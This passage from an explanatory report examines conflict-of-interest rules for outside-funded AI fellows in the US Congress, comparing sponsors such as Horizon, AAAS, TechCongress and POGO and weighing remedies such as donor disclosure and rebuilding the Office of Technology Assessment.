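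AAAS's main safeguard was to keep the companies out of staffing decisions. Its chief programme officer, Julia MacKenzie, said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where the fellow worked. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said they had no part in those decisions. None of the five companies paid for AAAS's wider fellowship programme that year, which got most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and non-profits.

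These are sensible precautions against a company placing a favoured candidate in a chosen office, but they do not address the Senate's test, which depends on what the fellow does after arriving. Stretton said most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee, and the comparison seems fair.

Kiri Wagstaff, the fellow in Kelly's office, had spent two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes analysing proposed AI legislation and developing ideas for new bills. One of those ideas became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Rounds introduced in July 2024 to create a national campaign teaching people what AI can and cannot do.

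Microsoft and OpenAI clearly have an interest in AI legislation, and the Senate restriction applies whether the funder would gain or lose, so it does not matter that the bill hardly looks like a favour to the industry. An office could argue that 35 per cent is not "primarily", although the Senate committee's current guidance omits that word. Under the stricter reading, Wagstaff's fellowship should not have included AI bills at all, which would have defeated the purpose of an AI fellowship.

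### Applying the rules to a licensing bill

Suppose a Horizon fellow helps a senator draft a bill requiring licences for advanced AI. Horizon pays the fellow, so Horizon is the sponsor. (Open Philanthropy may have paid some of the first cohort directly, as it had planned to.) The Senate's analysis also covers the sponsor's funders, so Open Philanthropy's interests count even if Horizon is as independent as Zwetsloot says. The House rule covers the sponsor and others affiliated with the fellow, but the House committee has not said whether a sponsor's donor is an affiliate.

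Open Philanthropy as an organisation would have made no money from the bill. But it called managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI one of its "top priorities" and said that US policy would shape those effects. That is almost certainly an interest in AI legislation. The Senate committee's example, of a sponsor interested in tax policy for small businesses, does not mention financial gain.

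The broad reading fits the text better than a narrower one. The best argument for a narrower reading is that the broad one would stop a health foundation from paying for a fellow who works on health. Fellows have worked in their sponsors' fields for decades, which suggests that many offices do read the rule narrowly. But offices often ignored the filing rules, so their habits are a poor guide to what the conflict rule means. A complaint under the House test would be weaker, because the complainant would have to argue that getting a policy one favours is a "benefit".

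Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic adds an indirect financial interest. The disagreement between Raji and Levine over which companies licensing would help matters a great deal in the House, but not in the Senate, where the fellow must stay away whoever is right.

Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The 2025 transfer largely addresses the suspicion of private gain. But if the charity also pays for fellowships, the transfer could make the funder's own conflict worse, because the charity would have more to give away when Anthropic did well.

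The Senate's forms would reveal little of this. Form 41.6 would give Horizon's name and the fellow's pay, but would not have to mention Open Philanthropy, Anthropic or the licensing bill. Most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, well below the 2026 threshold for personal financial disclosure. A fellow who used to work at OpenAI would therefore probably not have to report shares in the company. In the House there would be no form. Politico's articles do not mention whether the Senate host offices had filed their forms.

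On the text alone, the fellow should not work on the bill, though in practice the supervising senator would decide first. The Senate's separate ban on the appearance of a conflict is easier to apply. A former chair of a congressional ethics board has said publicly that the arrangement looks like an attempt to hide the funder, so it is hard to argue that it looks proper to outsiders.

### Reports since 2023

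In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's own profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described work "supporting export controls". This is better evidence of a fellow advancing a position than anything Politico reported about Horizon. Many effective altruists want to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as does Anthropic. But so do national security hawks, so the committee may well have assigned the fellow to work on its own policy. A complaint would still have to identify a benefit to Horizon or another affiliate.

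The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top-end chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it, so the fellow's role, if any, is not publicly known, as with Blumenthal's licensing plan. The article quoted Stretton calling the arrangement a conflict of interest, but the quotation dates from 2023 and was not about chips.

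Horizon told the Examiner that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations entirely direct the fellows' work. The newspaper counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices where Horizon had placed fellows. An unnamed source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The Examiner's 2026 article and a series of letters from Senator Ted Cruz in 2024 mainly concerned staff in the executive branch, where different rules apply.

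The Horizon Institute for Public Service has kept growing. In its 2025 call for applicants, it described a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni, though that includes people at agencies and think tanks. Horizon is now recruiting for placements that start in 2027. Fellows choose which hosts to pursue, while Horizon provides introductions and interview preparation, according to the call in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

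Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Horizon no longer depends on it alone, but Moskovitz and Tuna remain its largest known backers. Tax filings for 2022 to 2024 record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 grantmakers, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which largely pass on money for donors whose names need not appear in the filings. A senator would have to ask Horizon who those donors were in order to consider every source of a Horizon fellow's salary, as the Senate manual requires.

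## Should Congress rely on outside-funded AI fellows?

A senator could avoid all these conflicts by refusing outside-funded fellows. But the office would still need advice on AI, and the people most willing to give it often work for AI companies. The case for fellows therefore depends on how little AI expertise Congress has of its own.

### The shortage of expertise

Congress used to employ its own technology advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995 during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. A politically balanced board of 12 legislators oversaw the office, which wrote about 750 reports for committees. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) recounts this history and argues that lobbyists, companies and outside groups have filled the gap.

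Ordinary staff became scarcer too, at least in the House. POGO cites Brookings Institution figures showing that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, while the Senate lost only 35. Most of the AI fellows Politico wrote about worked in the Senate, which seems to be shorter on expertise than on staff.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that aides often come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. As late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*).

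The companies are much better staffed. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the final annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), adjusted for inflation. Six of the largest technology companies employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress, according to Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) in The American Prospect.

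Companies also reach staff through trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the ITI Institute, a technology industry non-profit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would bar states from making new AI regulations for three years, something the institute's parent organisation had lobbied for. The timing is weak evidence that the trip changed the bill, since a 269-page draft takes more than four days to write. But the trip is a fair example of who briefs congressional staff when Congress has few experts of its own.

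### TechCongress

Travis Moore founded TechCongress after relying on a company for advice. About a decade before the 2023 controversy, he was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman and had to work out Waxman's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. He told Bordelon that he asked a big technology company because nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, and that doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable".

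TechCongress sent its first fellows in 2016 and had placed 140 by February 2026, according to Roll Call. Moore modelled it on a programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. The 2026 cohort has 16 fellows, split equally between Democratic and Republican offices and committees, according to TechCongress (2026).

Moore argues that fellows' technical knowledge makes them "firmer checks on special interests". At least one example from TechCongress supports this. According to its *About Us*, its fellows helped draft a House antitrust subcommittee's report on technology monopolies, which the companies concerned are unlikely to have welcomed. But TechCongress, as the fellows' sponsor, chose the example, and the subcommittee might have reached the same conclusions without a fellow. Moore's argument also depends on who pays the fellows, because a fellow could use the same knowledge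 to help a company.

Early on, technology money did pay. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, provided seed funding along with the Ford Foundation, and the think tank New America housed the project until 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*. TechCongress now refuses money from companies and says that no funder provides more than 25 per cent of its budget. (A copy of the same policy on a job board puts the limit at 20 per cent, so the limit has probably changed at some point.)

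Its known recent funders are mostly large foundations. The Ford Foundation gave $615,000 for the year starting in October 2023, the Hewlett Foundation gave $250,000 for the two years starting in September 2024, and the Packard Foundation gave $450,000 in both 2023 and 2026.

Two other funders make it harder to regard TechCongress as a sponsor free of special interests. When TechCongress had placed just over 65 fellows, the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web announced an award that would increase the number of fellows in the programme by nearly half. The award does not break a ban on corporate money because the foundation is a non-profit, but the foundation shares its name with a cryptocurrency project and presumably has an interest in laws on cryptocurrency. TechCongress has also received $240,000 from Horizon, according to the grants database Impala, so Horizon's donors may have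 indirectly funded TechCongress.

Moore told Bordelon that TechCongress avoids fellowships centred on one technology and treats applicants who want to work only on AI or only on crypto as a "red flag". This helps keep out people who arrive with a cause. But TechCongress has not followed this policy strictly. In 2024 it announced a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, though in executive agencies rather than Congress, and for 2027 it hoped to recruit one or two fellows specialising in energy, government innovation or science policy.

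InfluenceWatch doubts that TechCongress is non-partisan, because Moore worked for a Democrat and the organisation promotes diversity in hiring. Placing fellows equally between Democratic and Republican offices is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouring one party, and anyone can check the balance by counting the offices.

### What sponsors promise and what outsiders can check

Sponsors' promises differ most on what happens after a fellow starts work. The table compares TechCongress's and POGO's published policies with what Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy and what AAAS told POGO and Politico. The information that Horizon refuses corporate money comes from a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs. "None mentioned" means that no rule appears in these sources, though the sponsor may have other internal rules.

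| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS | POGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | No corporate money; 25% limit per funder | No corporate or government money; refuses donors who seek specific policy outcomes | About 35% of the 2023 AI cohort's money came from five technology companies | None mentioned |
| Selection | Anonymous first review; no say for funders | Seeks a variety of perspectives; works independently of donors | No say for companies | Finalists disclose their affiliations |
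| Placement | Fellow and office choose each other; equal numbers by party | Fellow and host choose each other | No say for companies | None mentioned |
| Contact during the fellowship | Support and networking; supervisors need not check in | Occasional career and professional support | None mentioned | Pay, personnel and administrative matters only |
| Recusal | Fellow signs a statement that no conflict rules out taking part | None mentioned | None mentioned, but ethics committee staff usually train fellows | Fellow agrees to avoid issues that benefit POGO; may have to recuse or sell assets |
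| Public disclosure | Fellows and host offices | Fellows and placements | Incomplete directory of past fellows | Each fellow's stipend, length of service and supervising office |

TechCongress, Horizon and AAAS mainly try to stop donors from choosing the fellow or the office. POGO's written promise to avoid the issues POGO works on comes closest to the Senate's conflict test, which concerns the fellow's work. TechCongress's statement helps identify an applicant's shares, board seats and family interests, but it covers conflicts serious enough to keep someone out of the fellowship, not conflicts with bills that come up later.

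An outsider can check POGO's stipend reports, where fellows work, and how evenly a sponsor divides them between the parties. Donors are harder to check. TechCongress limits each donor to 25 per cent of its annual budget, so Ford's $615,000 in a single year would be allowed only if that year's budget was at least $2.46 million. Tax filings could confirm the budget, but an outsider would need every donor's contribution to test the limit properly.

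Outsiders have to take the sponsor's word for almost everything else. They can't tell whether Horizon has turned away a donor, whether POGO's staff have kept their conversations with fellows to pay and paperwork, or whether a fellow left the room when a certain bill came up. The host office would know if the fellow left the room, but the sponsor might not, especially if it keeps its distance as it should.

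### When a funder stands to profit

In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves, who then led the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Both companies said they had no role in choosing the fellows or their offices.

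The companies' reply, like AAAS's, doesn't address the main worry. A company can benefit from a fellow it didn't choose if the fellow knows where the salary comes from and may want a job there later. According to TechCongress's *Application & Fellowship Resources*, about a third of its fellows go back to industry, in more policy-oriented roles. Zwetsloot's answer to a similar question was that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. That is plausible, but while it is a reason not to ban former employees, it doesn't justify letting the companies pay them while they work for a senator.

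Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive behind the AAAS programme, defended the companies' funding by arguing that good policy requires talking to people "who actually are doing the stuff". Congress can talk to those people by inviting a company's engineers to a meeting or hearing, where everyone knows who employs them.

A fairly simple remedy is for sponsors to refuse money from companies whose business the fellows will help regulate. TechCongress appears to manage without such money, so a rule against it would not have to end technology fellowships.

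### Which issues get expert attention

Refusing corporate money would not stop a foundation from deciding which subjects get experts. If one donor pays for many specialists in catastrophic AI risk and nobody pays for specialists in biased hiring software, Congress may end up with more bills about catastrophic risk. This could happen even if every fellow were honest and no donor tried to influence their work.

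Zwetsloot says that Horizon lets fellows and hosts set the agenda. Its fellows have worked on subjects including technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and auditing AI tools for equity, which suggests that not every fellow works on catastrophic risks. But the objection is about the mix of people available to hosts, who can choose only from those a sponsor has recruited. Horizon says that most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, the two fields Open Philanthropy had emphasised when it created the programme.

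The effect of outside-funded fellows on AI legislation is unknown. Politico did not compare offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not, and an office that already cares about AI risk is more likely to want a fellow who knows about it. The objection that donors shape Congress's supply of experts also applies to health foundations and engineering societies, which have done this for decades without much complaint. It seems more serious in AI because Congress has few AI experts of its own to balance the ones donors provide.

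Recusal would be a poor remedy because it would remove the office's only expert. A wider range of funders would help more, as would fellowships that recruit generalists. Public funding would help most, because Congress could then decide for itself which subjects it needed to understand.

### Donors behind the sponsor

Sponsors also fund one another, which makes the original donor harder to find. Besides its grants to TechCongress and AAAS, Horizon gave $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has funded technology staff in the executive branch. Tax filings don't always identify the original donor. A 2024 grant of $7.5 million to Horizon came through the National Philanthropic Trust, and Grantable lists the grant's purpose only as "health".

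The ethics manual requires a Senate office to consider each source of a fellow's pay, which the office cannot do when a donor is anonymous. A sponsor might argue that anonymous donors are harmless because a fellow cannot do favours for someone they cannot identify. This argument has some merit, but it holds only if the donor's identity stays secret, and a donor can always tell people about the gift.

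Publishing the names of a sponsor's donors and the amounts they gave would solve most of this problem with little burden. The public can already find out who paid for House aides' three-day trip to Austin, but has no similar right to know who paid for a fellow's year in the same office. Disclosure would let other people look for conflicts of interest, though it would not remove them or widen the range of experts.

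### Fellows who leave after a year

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, raised a different objection with Bordelon. He said the fellowships are "not really directly addressing the problem" because fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up lasting knowledge.

TechCongress's best reply is that some fellows stay in Congress. By the end of 2025, 35 of its more than 130 fellows, about a quarter, had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) and its later account of the 2026 cohort. Of the five most recent to do so, one advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another advises the Senate's homeland security committee on AI and quantum technology.

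Broader claims about retention need more care. TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows "stay in the public sector". On its page for applicants, it says that about a third stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third go to industry. These figures agree only if civil society groups and think tanks count as the public sector. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that every Horizon fellow who had finished by the time of its review had stayed in "policy and public service roles", but the review came early in the programme's life, and that category may also include think tanks.

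One of TechCongress's safeguards makes turnover worse. According to its *How to host a fellow*, an office that has just had a TechCongress fellow usually cannot have another the next year, because fellows are not supposed to replace permanent staff. This is a sensible reading of the rule that fellowships must mainly educate the fellow, but it means an office may train someone in AI policy for a year and then have nobody to do that work.

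A lack of money, more than a lack of willingness, seems to keep fellows from staying in Congress. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay but just under a third were able to. No ethics rule would fix that, because offices need permanent jobs to offer them.

### Foundations, scientists and watchdogs

Open Philanthropy's defenders stress that it had nothing to sell. This matters because a foundation, unlike a company, doesn't have to consider profits. It can support a policy that brings it nothing and change its position without losing money, so it is less likely than a company to want a rule that it knows to be bad for the public.

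On the other hand, an office can more easily allow for a company's bias than for a foundation's. Hammond pointed out that Nvidia knows a lot about chips and that its revenue obviously affects its views on chip exports. An aide who hears from Nvidia knows what to discount, but may not know what a foundation believes about the distant future, or that many other experts disagree. A foundation's motives are less suspect than a company's, but its money can influence policy just as much.

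Treating every strong interest as disqualifying would affect many older programmes. The American Nuclear Society still awards congressional fellowships to two of its members each year, according to its *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* (2026). That standard would keep those fellows from working on nuclear policy, the subject they know best. It would also keep POGO's fellows from working on bills on congressional fellowships, which POGO has lobbied to change.

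POGO accepts this restriction for itself, so the strict standard is at least workable. But it is easier to follow for a watchdog with a few fellows and a limited set of causes than for a scientific society whose cause is a whole field of science. The Senate already applies a looser standard to fellows who are federal employees, barring them only from issues that could particularly benefit them or their positions. If Congress extended that approach, a nuclear engineer funded by a scientific society could explain reactor safety to a committee but not draft an amendment the society was lobbying for.

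The distinction would be harder to apply to a foundation that wants Congress to regulate AI, because almost any serious AI bill would relate to its goal. Congress could still separate explaining how a model works from arguing for a licensing scheme, though in a small office the same person often does both. Funding fellows with money from many unrelated donors who don't share a single cause avoids more of this difficulty than a more detailed rule would.

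### Paying for experts inside Congress

Most people on both sides of the argument would prefer Congress to hire its own experts. Graves called relying on fellows "suboptimal" but thought programmes such as TechCongress and AAAS were a valuable "stopgap" if Congress would not pay for permanent staff. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had an AAAS AI fellow, called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts and said Wyden supported more money for staff so that offices would need fewer fellows. Kosar regards privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, but asked Transformer why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

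The sponsors agree that Congress should not rely on fellowships alone in the long term. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves". The Hewlett Foundation wrote in a grant description that TechCongress will have succeeded when it is no longer necessary. Congress has taken over a fellowship's work once, on a small scale. In 2020 TechCongress started a temporary fellowship to help Congress move its work online during the pandemic, and the House then created and paid for its own digital service.

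Max Moran wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Graves estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year, up from $22 million when the OTA closed. Germany kept its version, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has expanded its technology assessment team from 49 staff in 2019 to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

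A new Office of Technology Assessment would not do everything a fellow does. The original office mainly wrote reports for committees, and a member facing a vote on an amendment the next morning needs an aide who can read it that night. Committees have some technical staff, but the majority party hires most of them, and members outside the relevant committees have less access to their help. Congress would need both an advisory body and more money for aides.

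Congress can't match AI companies' pay, but that may matter less than it seems. Horizon's fellows already accept much less than they could earn in the private sector, and Horizon looks for people who would later work for a government salary. The political obstacle is probably larger, because voters tend to assume that Congress already has too many staff, according to Transformer, and so few politicians want to argue for more.

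In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was trying to hire an AI fellow directly onto his personal staff, to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin describes the post as a staff job but does not say who will pay for it. If the money comes from Moran's office budget, the fellow will be an ordinary House employee, bound by the House code and with no outside sponsor. If an outside group pays, the arrangement will be hard to reconcile with guidance from the House Ethics Committee, on which Moran sits, that an organisation unaffiliated with any congressional office should run the fellowship.
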